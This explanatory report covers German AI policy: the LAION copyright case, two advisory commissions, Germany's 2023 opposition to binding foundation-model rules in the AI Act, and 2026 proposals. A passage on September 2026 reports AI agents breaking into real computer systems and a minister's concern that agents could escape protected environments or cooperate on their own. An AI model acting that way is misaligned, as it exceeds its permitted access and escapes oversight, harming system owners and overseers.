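The photographer Robert Kneschke is suing LAION for an injunction because it copied one of his pictures. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of the photograph from a stock photo agency's website to compare the image with its caption. The website forbade access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". The dispute concerns only this download, since the published dataset contains just a link, and the courts have not had to decide whether training a model on the picture would be legal.

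German copyright law, following a 2019 EU directive, has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. Section 44b allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rights holder has objected in machine-readable form. Section 60d allows non-commercial research organisations to do so even if the rights holder has objected.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024 because LAION's work was research. According to Pesch's *The case of LAION* (2025), the court reasoned that making a dataset and offering it free of charge is non-commercial, whatever other people do with it later. On 10 December 2025, Hamburg's higher regional court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) rejected Kneschke's appeal and held that both exceptions applied. The agency's ban was in ordinary language, and Kneschke had not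 shown that machines could read it in 2021, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). The court left open what form an objection must take today.

The ruling angered organisations for visual artists. photoscala's *OLG-Urteil im Fall LAION* (2026) reports that AG Bildkunst, which represents image creators, sees it as a guide to getting around copyright, in which a non-profit copies the pictures and a company then earns money with the result. The early history of Stable Diffusion fits that description fairly well. AG Bildkunst also says that the judges counted companies' later use as applied research. According to the Federal Court of Justice's summary, the judges counted only the making of the dataset as applied research and held that commercial use by others didn't change this.

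The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the case on 3 September 2026. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the court was about to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, while the European Commission was considering whether to revise the copyright rules. *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. If the court refers the case, a final judgment will probably take more than another year.

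The outcome also matters for safety research. If Kneschke wins, publishing a training dataset will become riskier than keeping it secret, because photographers can search a public list for their pictures but cannot search data that a company does not disclose. Photographers can fairly reply that this justifies making companies disclose their data, not letting LAION copy pictures without asking.

### What LAION has done since

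LAION's recent work consists mostly of datasets and tools. As of autumn 2026, its newest large dataset is LAION-BVD, a collection of video for research, which it made with Schölkopf, Matthias Bethge and others from Tübingen. LAION put the dataset's size at 13 million hours in the announcement but lists 10 million among the key figures on its website. With Intel, LAION has also released EmoNet, a set of open tools for recognising emotions. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work in most cases, but LAION cannot stop employers who download the tools from using them for this.

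LAION's other projects include a platform where people compare how well AI voices act, and a voice assistant for schools, according to the association. It now says it releases each dataset with documentation of its access conditions and intended uses. It is also raising money, computing time and storage for open foundation models for mathematics and physics, for biology, and for simulating the physical world. The old dispute is most likely to return over the biology models, since a model that helps to design a useful protein may also help to design a harmful one, and in its appeal for donations LAION does not name any test that such a model would have to pass before release.

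## What did Germany's AI commissions recommend?

Two advisory commissions in Germany studied AI between 2018 and 2020. They dealt mostly with what rules should apply when a bank, an employer or a public office uses software to make decisions about people, rather than with who may release a powerful model, the issue in the LAION dispute. The federal government appointed the Data Ethics Commission, a panel of experts. The Enquete Commission on artificial intelligence belonged to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, and included both members of parliament and outside experts.

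| | Data Ethics Commission | Enquete Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Federal government, July 2018 | Bundestag, June 2018 |
| Members | 16 experts | 19 members of parliament and 19 experts |
| Task | Ethical guidelines and recommendations on algorithmic decisions, AI and data | Effects of AI on society and the economy, with recommendations for lawmakers |
| Method | Monthly meetings of at least two days, a public conference and a retreat | 94 meetings of the full commission and its project groups |
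| Length of work | 15 months | About two years |
| Result | 75 recommendations on 240 pages, 23 October 2019 | Report of about 800 pages, 28 October 2020 |

Five of the 16 members of the Data Ethics Commission (2019) were law professors. One of them, Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna, co-chaired it with Christiane Woopen, a medical ethicist from Cologne. Other members included Wolfgang Wahlster of DFKI, Dieter Kempf of the Federation of German Industries and Paul Nemitz of the European Commission. Klaus Müller represented consumers as head of the federation vzbv. In 2022 he became president of the Bundesnetzagentur, now the central German authority for the AI Act.

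The government wanted the panel's report within a year. According to FIfF (2020), an association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility, this was a challenge because people from different disciplines use the same words to mean different things and need time to get used to each other. The Enquete had longer, but its members also had to negotiate with political opponents. Project groups on areas such as the economy, health and work each wrote their own part of its report.

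### The criticality pyramid

The Data Ethics Commission treated AI as only one kind of algorithmic system. A simple formula that wrongly denies somebody a loan can do as much damage as a neural network, so the panel wanted the same rules for both. It recommended stricter rules for systems with higher "criticality", which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society, which may be greater than the sum of the individual harms. The panel also considered how much the software contributes to a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, and the operator's market power.

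The result was a pyramid with five levels. The panel's executive summary describes the levels in general terms, so the examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed measures | Possible example | The example under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures | A spam filter | No obligations |
| 2 | Some | Transparency, a published risk assessment, checks after launch | An online shop's program that changes prices during the day | No obligations |
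| 3 | Regular or significant | Also approval before use, such as a licence | Software that ranks job applicants | High risk |
| 4 | Serious | Also a live interface through which supervisors can watch the system at any time | A credit score on which nearly all banks rely | High risk |
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban | A state system that tracks everybody's movements | Prohibited in part |

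The same software can fall on different levels depending on how it is used. The credit score in the table might fall on level 3 if only one small lender used it, because a customer it misjudged could borrow elsewhere. When nearly every bank relies on the score, the same mistake can prevent a person from borrowing at all.

Industry thought the panel saw danger everywhere. Bitkom's *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020) objected that, under the panel's definition, even the algorithm in a drinks machine had some potential for harm. That is true, but a drinks machine would hardly need special rules in practice. Wendehorst's later review of the panel's work, *Datenethikkommission revisited* (2024), emphasised that the pyramid has a large "green zone".

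Like the pyramid, the AI Act leaves most systems free of special rules and bans a few. Between those extremes it has fewer levels and is mostly milder. It combines levels 3 and 4 into one high-risk tier, where providers of most stand-alone systems assess their own compliance and need no licence from an authority. It doesn't require live interfaces. It lists the high-risk uses, whereas the panel wanted general criteria that would also cover unforeseen uses. It covers only AI, so it may not apply to a simple formula written by hand.

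The panel wanted operators to label a system at any level if people might mistake it for a human and this could be ethically problematic. In its response to the report, vzbv (2019) pointed out that people no longer always noticed when a phone call came from a machine. The AI Act's duty to identify chatbots is a similar response to the same problem.

### Did the pyramid influence the AI Act?

Germany's Data Ethics Commission recommended an EU regulation on algorithmic systems, and 18 months later, in April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Christiane Wendehorst, who co-chaired the German panel, says that the EU legislator followed the panel's theoretical concepts, including the criticality pyramid, but her former role gives her an interest in this account.

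The European Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 described the German pyramid, a proposed five-level system ranging from no regulation to a complete ban. It mentioned the plan when warning that member states might each go their own way, alongside a Danish data ethics seal and a voluntary certificate in Malta. The German plan thus served as a reason to act rather than as a model. The White Paper mainly separated high-risk uses from all others, while the Commission's 2021 proposal had four tiers.

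Alongside the proposal, the European Commission also filed a study with sections on the panel's classification and on Australia, Canada and Japan. Germany was not the only possible source of the idea, since Canada already sorted automated government decisions into four levels of impact in 2019. In the impact assessment, the European Commission traces the preparatory work to its own High-Level Expert Group of 52 specialists, which began in 2018.

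Nemitz, an adviser in the European Commission's justice department, had helped write the German report and could have passed on its ideas without leaving a written record. The pyramid probably made a graded law look more workable to officials in Brussels, but the documents don't show that they took the tiers from it.

### What the Enquete Commission wanted

The Enquete Commission's recommendations are harder to sum up because they come from separate groups and address the Bundestag, the federal government and the states. The project group on the economy compared strengths and weaknesses in manufacturing, trade, finance and farming, then listed the measures that a majority of its members found most urgent, beginning with a stock of data specifically for AI.

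The Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's group on work, education and research considered AI's development too fast and its purposes too varied ("zu schnell und zu vielfältig") for detailed rules, according to the commission's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020). It recommended that lawmakers concentrate on the general framework and enable those who set norms to act for themselves. In working life, those who set norms are presumably mainly employers and trade unions. Only 6 per cent of German companies used AI in 2020.

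The report also contains 71 dissenting opinions, about one for every eleven pages, and six replies to them. René Röspel, who spoke for the Social Democrats on the commission, admitted in SPD-Fraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) that members had sometimes quarrelled. There are so many dissents partly because an Enquete lets members attach their objections to a joint text. But the dissents weaken the report as advice, because a minister who disliked a recommendation could often find an objection to it in the same volume. Bitkom (2020) praised the report as a reference work, a description that suits a book to consult better than a programme to carry out.

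### General-purpose systems and loss of control

None of the Data Ethics Commission's 40 recommendations on algorithmic systems mentions models without a fixed purpose or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people. The commission took it as "incontrovertible fact" that technology should serve humans and not the other way round. People who fear losing control of AI share this aim but doubt that anyone yet knows how to guarantee it for very capable systems.

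The panel did worry about losing control in a more everyday sense. It distinguished decisions that people make with the help of a calculation, decisions in which the software's output restricts their "capacity for self-determination", and decisions that software carries out alone. A clerk who formally decides but never dares to contradict a score belongs in the second group. The panel wanted more protection for people affected by such decisions, and it wanted a human to be able to override any machine that enforces the law.

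The panel came closest to discussing AGI when it addressed liability. In 2017 the European Parliament had raised the idea of making highly autonomous systems legal persons that pay for the damage they cause. The panel rejected this "electronic person", calling the idea "ethically indefensible" if it rests on a "purported equivalence between human and machine" and useless if it merely creates a new type of company.

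The political setting encouraged this focus. The federal government's AI strategy of November 2018 expressly dealt with "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve particular problems. Writing about the Enquete's results in *Enquete-Kommission KI veröffentlicht Ergebnisse*, the Christian Democrat member of parliament Andreas Steier said that people are at the centre and AI must serve them, "nicht umgekehrt" (not the reverse), which is almost the panel's wording. The same month the Enquete reported, the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, asked the German Ethics Council to examine AI. The council's opinion, presented in March 2023, discusses whether strong machine intelligence is possible (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023).

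### What became of the recommendations

Wendehorst concluded in January 2024 that lawmakers had addressed the overwhelming majority of the panel's 75 recommendations "in one form or another". This is a generous test, since it also counts laws that do the opposite of what the panel advised. She noted that the EU had done most of the work, and that Germany had acted almost only where interest groups applied strong pressure. The entries marked "unsolved" in the table follow her review.

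| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| EU regulation of algorithms according to risk | AI Act, for AI only |
| Rights for people who help to generate data, but no ownership of data | EU Data Act |
| Modern product liability | New EU directive of 2024 |
| Operators liable for autonomous systems as they are for human helpers | Unsolved in January 2024 |
| Strict limits on personalised risk assessment, for example by insurers | Unsolved in January 2024 |
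| New rules on a dead person's digital messages and accounts | Unsolved in January 2024 |
| Supervision by existing sectoral authorities, with a national centre of expertise to help them | Similar structure in Germany's KI-MIG of 2026, with the Bundesnetzagentur as coordinator |
| Licences and live supervision for critical systems | Not in the AI Act as a general rule |

The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability but dropped it in 2025. Consumers and job applicants harmed by an algorithm therefore still depend largely on older national rules to prove who was at fault.

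The Enquete commission had less visible effect. *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, the government's answer to a parliamentary question from the Greens, reprints their remark that such a commission has an effect only if the government takes up its recommendations and, where possible, carries them out promptly. The final report came out only eleven months before the next election. By then the European Commission was also preparing its own law, which limited what Germany could usefully decide alone.

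### Why rules for uses fitted foundation models badly

Most of these recommendations predate ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. When the Data Ethics Commission reported, OpenAI was still holding back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. GPT-3, which could handle many tasks without special training, came out a few months before the Enquete finished. The European Commission's 2021 proposal also had no rules for such models, and a critique of the proposal by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, left general-purpose AI to a later phase of the institute's work.

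The pyramid assigns levels by use, but a foundation model has no particular use when its developer releases it. Customers can build a spam filter, a pricing program or a tool for ranking job applicants on the same model. If supervisors put the model on level 3 because of the ranking tool, the spam filter needs a licence too. If they put it on level 1 because nobody has used it yet, no one examines it before companies build it into thousands of products.

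The panel also placed most duties on operators, who were to assess the risks and describe the data and the model. Not all operators can do this. A bank that commissions its own scoring program can, but a small German firm that rents access to an American language model doesn't know what the training data contained, and the developer may never learn what the firm uses the model for. The panel had said that regulators should look at the whole system from development to use, but it did not divide the duties among the companies involved.

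Some dangers also involve no operator in the panel's sense. If somebody asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen, neither the developer nor any customer chose that use. People worried about catastrophic risk consider this the most important case, and it does not appear in a list of uses.

The older approach still has much in its favor. A model harms a job applicant only when an employer relies on it, and the employer can explain or correct the decision. Model-level tests can't cover every setting in which a model might be used. The federal government made a similar case in 2023. The argument is convincing for discrimination and faulty decisions, but much weaker for abilities that a model has in every use.

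The panel's report could have supported a different answer. Its criteria for criticality included irreversible effects and damage to society as a whole, which fit a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The panel also recommended special duties for large online platforms that decide which news people see, because they act as gatekeepers, and it considered licences for them. Applying this reasoning to the few developers of the most capable models would have produced something similar to the AI Act's category of systemic risk.

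In her 2024 slides, Wendehorst showed that category as an addition to the AI Act's pyramid. She thought almost all the panel's recommendations were by then settled or needed considerable rewording, and that a new commission would need a new mandate and some new members. The additional expertise she had in mind was mainly in the social sciences.

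## Why did Germany resist binding rules for foundation models?

The two commissions had wanted rules to depend on what a system is used for, and in 2023 Germany took this position in negotiations on foundation models. The federal government also wanted a German company to compete with OpenAI and feared that binding duties for developers would hold that company back.

### How the talks broke down

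An EU law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments vote. The two settle their differences in trilogues, which are closed negotiations with the Commission. A different member state chairs the Council every six months and negotiates on its behalf.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI, but the Council soon added some. *AI Act at risk* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, traces the changes. Under Slovenia's presidency, the draft covered a general-purpose system only once somebody sold or used it for a purpose the Act regulated. France then proposed certain duties for any such system that people might use in a high-risk area, and the Czech Republic wanted all the high-risk duties to apply. Governments were therefore moving towards binding rules before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

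The European Parliament went further in June 2023. Article 28b of its text set duties for every foundation model, whatever its use. Developers would have had to show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, had discussed the draft article that May in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, his statement to the Bundestag's digital committee. He asked how a small company was supposed to comply, and pointed out that it would have to hire or buy expertise in constitutional law, environmental protection, health and security at a cost nobody could predict.

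After a trilogue on 24 October, a compromise seemed close. Parliament gave up equal duties for all models and accepted two tiers, which Spain, as chair of the Council, put into a draft on 5 November. Under the draft, every provider would have to document its model and prove that it respected copyright. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to enter them in a public EU database, assess systemic risks and submit to audits. The negotiators still disagreed about how to define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to write the definition within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted it in the Act itself.

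A few days later, Germany, France and Italy came out against any rules for foundation models. The news service Table.Media (2023) reported that Parliament's representatives walked out of a negotiating session two hours early on Friday 10 November because Spain had no clear mandate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who left. According to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, he put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%" at that moment and at fifty-fifty a few days later. Time was short because a new Parliament would be elected in June 2024.

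Germany, France and Italy could block a law in the Council if one more member state, however small, voted no or abstained. A law needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The three countries have about 47 per cent of the population, so the other states cannot reach 65 per cent without them, but a blocking minority must include at least four states. By 21 November Table.Media expected that rules for foundation models would not win a majority in the Council.

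### The joint paper of November 2023

The governments of Italy, France and Germany described their alternative in a 2023 "non-paper", an informal document for negotiators, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They accepted the need for a comprehensive law on AI systems but objected to binding rules for the foundation models underlying those systems.

The German government argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in applications. Jascha Bareis objected in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that companies adapt the same model for uses ranging from cancer detection to welfare decisions, so a security gap or bias in the model spreads to all these products. He also thought that exempting foundation models from binding rules would shift the costs of compliance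 and liability from a few developers to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies.

The governments did not fully keep to their premise that the risk lay in applications. They wanted codes of conduct to protect foundation models against abuse, and they wanted developers to report on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. If all the risk lay in applications, there would be little reason to attack a model before anyone had built an application with it.

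For foundation models, they rejected "un-tested norms" in favour of "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the principles agreed in the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. There was a reasonable case for this, because in 2023 there was no accepted way to measure how dangerous a model was, and a code can be corrected faster than a law. But the proposed codes were as untested as the norms, and Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. The phrase "mandatory self-regulation" also confused reporters. A Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) described commitments that were voluntary yet binding on small and large companies, and DailyAI called the agreement stricter than the draft Act.

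The only fixed obligation was for each developer to publish a model card explaining how the model worked, what it could do and where its limits were. As examples of suitable content, the governments listed the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. A card like this helps firms that build products on a model. Andrulis himself had told the Bundestag that companies could only use AI responsibly if they understood their supplier's methods. However, developers would choose, run and describe their own tests, and the paper set no standard that a model had to meet, so a developer could publish a worrying result and release the model anyway.

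The governments also opposed separate tiers for small and large developers. According to The Decoder, they feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if a code bound only the big ones, most of them American. Critics of the tiered approach called it a "regulation within regulation", as Taylor Wessing reports. But duties that apply to every developer must be light enough for a start-up, which probably makes them too light for the company with the most dangerous model. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center wanted strict rules for the strongest models only, according to Table.Media.

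Germany's rejection of tiers is odd, since the stricter tier would have applied mainly to companies outside Europe and spared Aleph Alpha. Concern about customers' trust partly explains this. Aleph Alpha had also just announced $500 million in funding, and the government may have hoped the company would soon be strong enough to fall into the stricter tier itself.

There would be no sanctions at first. Companies could report a developer who broke the code to a supervisory body, which would publish suspected violations. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, the EU could introduce penalties after analysing them and assessing the likely impact of penalties. The governments did not say how long the observation period should last.

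Publicity can hurt a company that sells to banks and ministries, so such a system would have had some effect. But customers receive a finished model and would rarely notice that its developer had skipped a test. The later penalties would have applied only to missing transparency, so a developer who openly described a dangerous model would not have been penalized. They would also have come late, because a new sanctions system could have started only after the observation period, and the AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

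### The December agreement and Germany's approval

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It kept the two tiers but weakened the duties and replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All developers would publish model cards, and training compute would initially determine which models carried systemic risk. The text provided for non-binding codes of practice and did not mention sanctions, according to Taylor Wessing.

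Reuters had expected the joint paper to speed up the negotiations, but Parliament rejected it. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* described the paper as a U-turn that made a compromise less likely. On 28 November, AI experts warned the German government in a letter that people would regard a weakened or failed Act as a "historic failure". ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reports that Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, also urged the three countries not to give in to the technology industry.

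The last trilogue began on 6 December, and by early the next morning the negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose AI. The Commission would keep a list of models with systemic risk, and providers would publish detailed summaries of their training content, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, said on 7 December that the Act was in better shape than people had thought two days earlier (transcript by the Science Media Center (2023)). Disagreement over police use of AI then held up the talks, and the negotiators reached a final deal on 8 December, after about 36 hours.

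In late January 2024, it was still uncertain whether Germany would approve the Act. On 26 January, the KI Bundesverband (2024), an association of about 450 AI companies, advised the government not to reject it. The association disliked the Act's definition of AI and wanted changes soon after adoption. But it feared that a failure just before the European elections would leave companies without clear rules for months, and asked whether a political signal was worth that. It also argued that surveillance of public spaces was a security policy matter that other bodies should settle separately, so the remaining objections in Germany went beyond foundation models.

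The ambassadors of all 27 member states, including Germany's, approved the text on 2 February. Parliament adopted it in March and the Council in May.

### What the ministries wanted

The economy ministry (BMWK), led by Robert Habeck of the Greens, worried about dependence on American companies. *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), the ministry's internal briefing of 18 April for a video conference with German firms, documents this concern and notes that 73 per cent of large models since 2017 had come from the United States and 15 per cent from China. Private investors had put 47 billion dollars into AI in the United States in 2022, compared with 2 billion in Germany.

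The officials expected that German firms would have to share sensitive data with foreign suppliers and would find it hard to switch, and that trained specialists might emigrate. They thought that Germany could still catch up but that the "window of opportunity" would close. They cited two German models as relatively successful: Luminous, from Aleph Alpha, and Stable Diffusion, which they credited to Munich's LMU university.

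The briefing recommended that companies invest more, and did not ask for weaker rules. Officials listed influence on how models met regulatory requirements, including those of the AI Act, among the benefits of having German models. Fear of dependence therefore did not have to lead Germany to the position it took in November 2023. A lack of money may help to explain why it did, since opposing a regulation costs the budget nothing. The officials doubted that the budget could pay for a state contribution and advised the ministry's leaders to discuss one only if others brought it up.

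Habeck publicly left some room for rules. After meeting French and Italian officials and technology companies in October, he called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". Volker Wissing, the digital minister from the liberal FDP, was more resistant to rules. According to DailyAI, he told Reuters that Germany had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to "play in the top AI league worldwide".

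The justice ministry under Marco Buschmann, also of the FDP, shared formal responsibility for the AI Act with Habeck's ministry. But Habeck and Wissing represented Germany in the talks on the joint paper, so the ministries for industry and technology largely shaped Germany's position on foundation models.

### How much did Aleph Alpha's lobbying matter?

Aleph Alpha had exceptional access to the government. Between June and November 2023 it had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Habeck, Wissing and Chancellor Olaf Scholz, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence on the EU. Andrulis also attended the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg in August, where he met the whole government. Lobbying papers that the German organisation LobbyControl obtained show the company wanted rules for applications but not for models.

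Aleph Alpha needed little money for this. It first appeared in the Bundestag's lobby register on 17 August 2023. For that year it reported spending between 30,001 and 40,000 euros on lobbying and employing the equivalent of 0.35 full-time staff, according to the register's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). By comparison, technology companies together spent more than 97 million euros a year on lobbying the EU institutions, by an estimate that Verfassungsblog cites. Aleph Alpha also belonged to two associations, Bitkom and the KI Bundesverband, which lobbied for their members.

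Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral had a decisive influence against stricter rules, and that they served the interests of the American companies. Good evidence supports part of this. Aleph Alpha's demand matched the government's position, and its contacts with the government came in the months before Germany changed course. Andrulis said afterwards that the Act was now "fine" and that a lot of work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line".

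But the meetings do not prove that the company changed the ministers' minds. The economy ministry already saw dependence on American models as an acute threat in April, before the period in which the campaigners counted the meetings. Germany also had a long tradition of regulating uses of technology, and the Commission had based its own proposal on such rules. Aleph Alpha most likely gave a willing government a precise demand and a company to defend. Mistral had a similar role in France, where former minister Cédric O lobbied for it.

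Some of Andrulis's arguments were better than the campaigners suggest. He said uncertain rules were already costing companies money, because customers negotiating contracts demanded that suppliers meet duties that were not yet law. Large American companies could afford many lawyers, and he thought this partly explained why they called for strong regulation. But his argument about company size became weaker during the year. In May he compared Aleph Alpha's 28 million euros in funding with the billions behind OpenAI. By November Aleph Alpha had announced many times its earlier funding, and under the tiered draft the expensive duties applied only to the strongest models.

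### What Germany asked for and what it got

| Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|
| Rules for applications, none for the technology | A separate chapter for general-purpose models |
| Codes of conduct in place of legal duties | Legal duties, with a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to meet them |
| A model card for every foundation model | Technical documentation, information for customers, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content |
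| The same approach for all developers | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| No sanctions at first | Fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover, a year after the duties began |
| A governance body that could write guidelines and check model cards | The AI Office, which can also demand access to a model or ask a provider to withdraw it |
| A distinction between models and general-purpose systems | The same distinction |

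Germany lost on the main points, since the Act has binding rules for models, two tiers and fines. It did better on the details, as a code helps developers comply and the Commission could not impose fines for the first year. Model cards also survived in practice. A presentation by Sohn, a lawyer at Aleph Alpha, listed the model card as one way to give customers the information that Article 53 requires (Sohn, 2024).

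How much Germany's resistance achieved depends on which earlier draft the final law is compared with. Developers gained a lot compared with Parliament's text of June 2023, because most of them no longer have to prove that they have reduced risks to fundamental rights or democracy. Corporate Europe Observatory considers this a major victory for the big technology companies. But Parliament had already given up equal duties for all models in October. The Spanish draft of 5 November already had much the same structure as the final law, with documentation and copyright duties for all developers and an assessment of systemic risks for the strongest models, so Germany risked the whole law that month for fairly small changes.

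### What the threshold meant for German firms

For developers, the most important number in the Act is the threshold of 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk. The rule of thumb that put Kolibri far below it counts six operations per parameter and training token, a factor that comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then needs about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens therefore takes:

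6 × 70 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about one twenty-fourth of the threshold for systemic risk and about four times the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model. The developer would therefore have to document the model and respect copyright, but would not have to assess systemic risks. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system in the world above the systemic-risk threshold.

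A German company could still have reached the threshold. The same model, trained on as much text as Kolibri, would take about 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just over it. But that is about twenty times the computation Kolibri needed, so in practice the cost of chips kept German firms in the lower tier.

The Act probably affects most German companies through other provisions, because far more of them use models than train them. A firm that builds a product on another company's model has a legal right to information about that model, which a code without penalties could not have guaranteed. If the product counts as high-risk, the firm must also meet the requirements for that tier. For these companies the Act is close to what Germany wanted in 2023, since their duties depend on how they use the model.

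Only ten months after the joint paper, Aleph Alpha left the race that had justified the government's concern. Its French counterpart, Mistral, had also argued that Europe needed independent AI, but had already announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024 that included a 15 million euro investment. Aleph Alpha still lobbies, but now about how authorities apply the Act. In July 2026 it asked for uniform rules across Europe with little bureaucracy, and for attention to the interests of providers based in Germany, according to the Lobbyregister's *praxisnahe und bürokratiearme Umsetzung der Europäischen Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2026).

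### Relief for industrial AI

Under Chancellor Friedrich Merz, whose government took office in May 2025, Germany shifted its focus from AI models to their uses. Karsten Wildberger, the Christian Democratic minister for digital affairs, told the Bundestag on 20 March 2026 that the government urgently wanted to improve the EU's AI rules and was therefore taking an active part in the Digital Omnibus talks (Wildberger 2026, *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*).

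His main example was a founder in Munich who had developed AI that made production up to 20 per cent more efficient. Her first customer was an American company, because the legal framework in the United States was quicker and easier to deal with. He said that if Europe regulated away every risk from the start, others would set the standards. In the same speech he called safety a "moat", an advantage that protects a company from competitors, especially in health care, public administration and industry.

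Germany sought lighter rules for industrial AI, such as software that controls a press or a robot in a factory. Manufacturers argue that EU product law already requires them to prove that a machine is safe, so a second procedure for the AI adds cost but not much safety. This argument is convincing when the AI has a narrow task and ordinary machine tests would reveal a failure, but less so for systems that keep learning after approval, a problem that DLR is studying.

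The Omnibus's delay of the high-risk duties for AI in machinery helps German machine builders, but it is in tension with the 2023 joint paper, in which Germany argued that the EU should regulate applications because the risks lie there. By 2026 Germany wanted lighter rules for an important group of applications. The Commission can already fine the providers of general-purpose models, while the main rules for risky applications will start later, which is almost the reverse of what Germany had asked for. Both positions make sense as attempts to protect German industry, but they are hard to reconcile as views about where the risks lie.

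### Wildberger's proposals of September 2026

Wildberger sounded different in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into real computer systems in several incidents and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of the most advanced models. He told the Süddeutsche Zeitung that the speed of events surprised him, and that people did not yet have the technical means to control agents if they could escape a protected environment or start to cooperate on their own. The National Security Council, which Merz chairs, discussed AI on 14 September.

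He called for an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States would first agree on principles that companies and developers would accept under any political system. The authority would need its own technical skills to keep up with developers, and states would have to decide how much to let each other see. He said only an agreement between the United States and China could solve the problem.

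The nuclear comparison has two weaknesses. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, but anyone can quickly copy a model's parameters, so an AI authority would probably have to watch data centres and large stocks of chips instead. The IAEA also has least power over the states that matter most here, the United States and China. Both are recognised nuclear powers and open civilian facilities to its inspectors only under voluntary agreements. President Trump called the debate about AI risk a "sick conspiracy against AI", and at the end of September he promised never to stifle the technology. Washington and Beijing did agree that month on a channel for AI incidents and on further talks, which is much less than inspections but addresses some of the same issues.

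Wildberger also demanded that companies report AI safety incidents, which the AI Act already partly requires. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk, a tier Germany had opposed, must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Providers of high-risk systems will have a similar duty. A new rule could still fill gaps, because it is doubtful whether the Act covers a break-in by an unreleased model that its developer is testing outside Europe. Closing that gap would require cooperation from the country where the developer is based.

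The biggest change is in what the government wants to regulate. In another September interview, Wildberger suggested that states could agree not to develop certain capabilities, or not to make them available. Such an agreement would limit the technology itself, regardless of its use, which the joint paper had rejected. He also said that companies must make sure products are safe before releasing them, which goes further than requiring a model card and an observation period.

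But like the economy ministry in April 2023, he still sees dependence as the main danger for Europe. He told the Süddeutsche Zeitung that Europe did not have enough control over the decisive stages of the AI business, and he wants European AI that is "built differently". He has spoken against new super-authorities in Germany, and the institute that opened in August can study models but can't forbid anything. Germany also has less to lose from a strict line on frontier models than it did in 2023, when the government had Aleph Alpha to protect. By October 2026 that company was about to become part of a Canadian group, and the rules Wildberger proposed would fall mostly on the American developers whose agents had caused the September debate.

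## How did German civil society engage with the AI Act?

In 2023, most of the German civil society groups that took part in the debate wanted binding duties for the developers of foundation models, which the German government opposed. They argued mainly from harms they already saw, such as discrimination, surveillance and the unpaid use of creative work, and few mentioned catastrophes. Business associations mostly leaned towards the government's position, although their members did not all agree.

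### Why regulate the model itself?

In spring 2023, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, called on the government to support rules for AI developers. It adopted five recommendations by an international group of researchers that included Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of the big AI companies. The researchers argued that nobody can fix a model's faults separately in each product that uses it. For example, a town that uses another company's language model in its benefits chatbot can check the answers but can't change the training data. They also wanted to stop developers from using a standard disclaimer to avoid responsibility.

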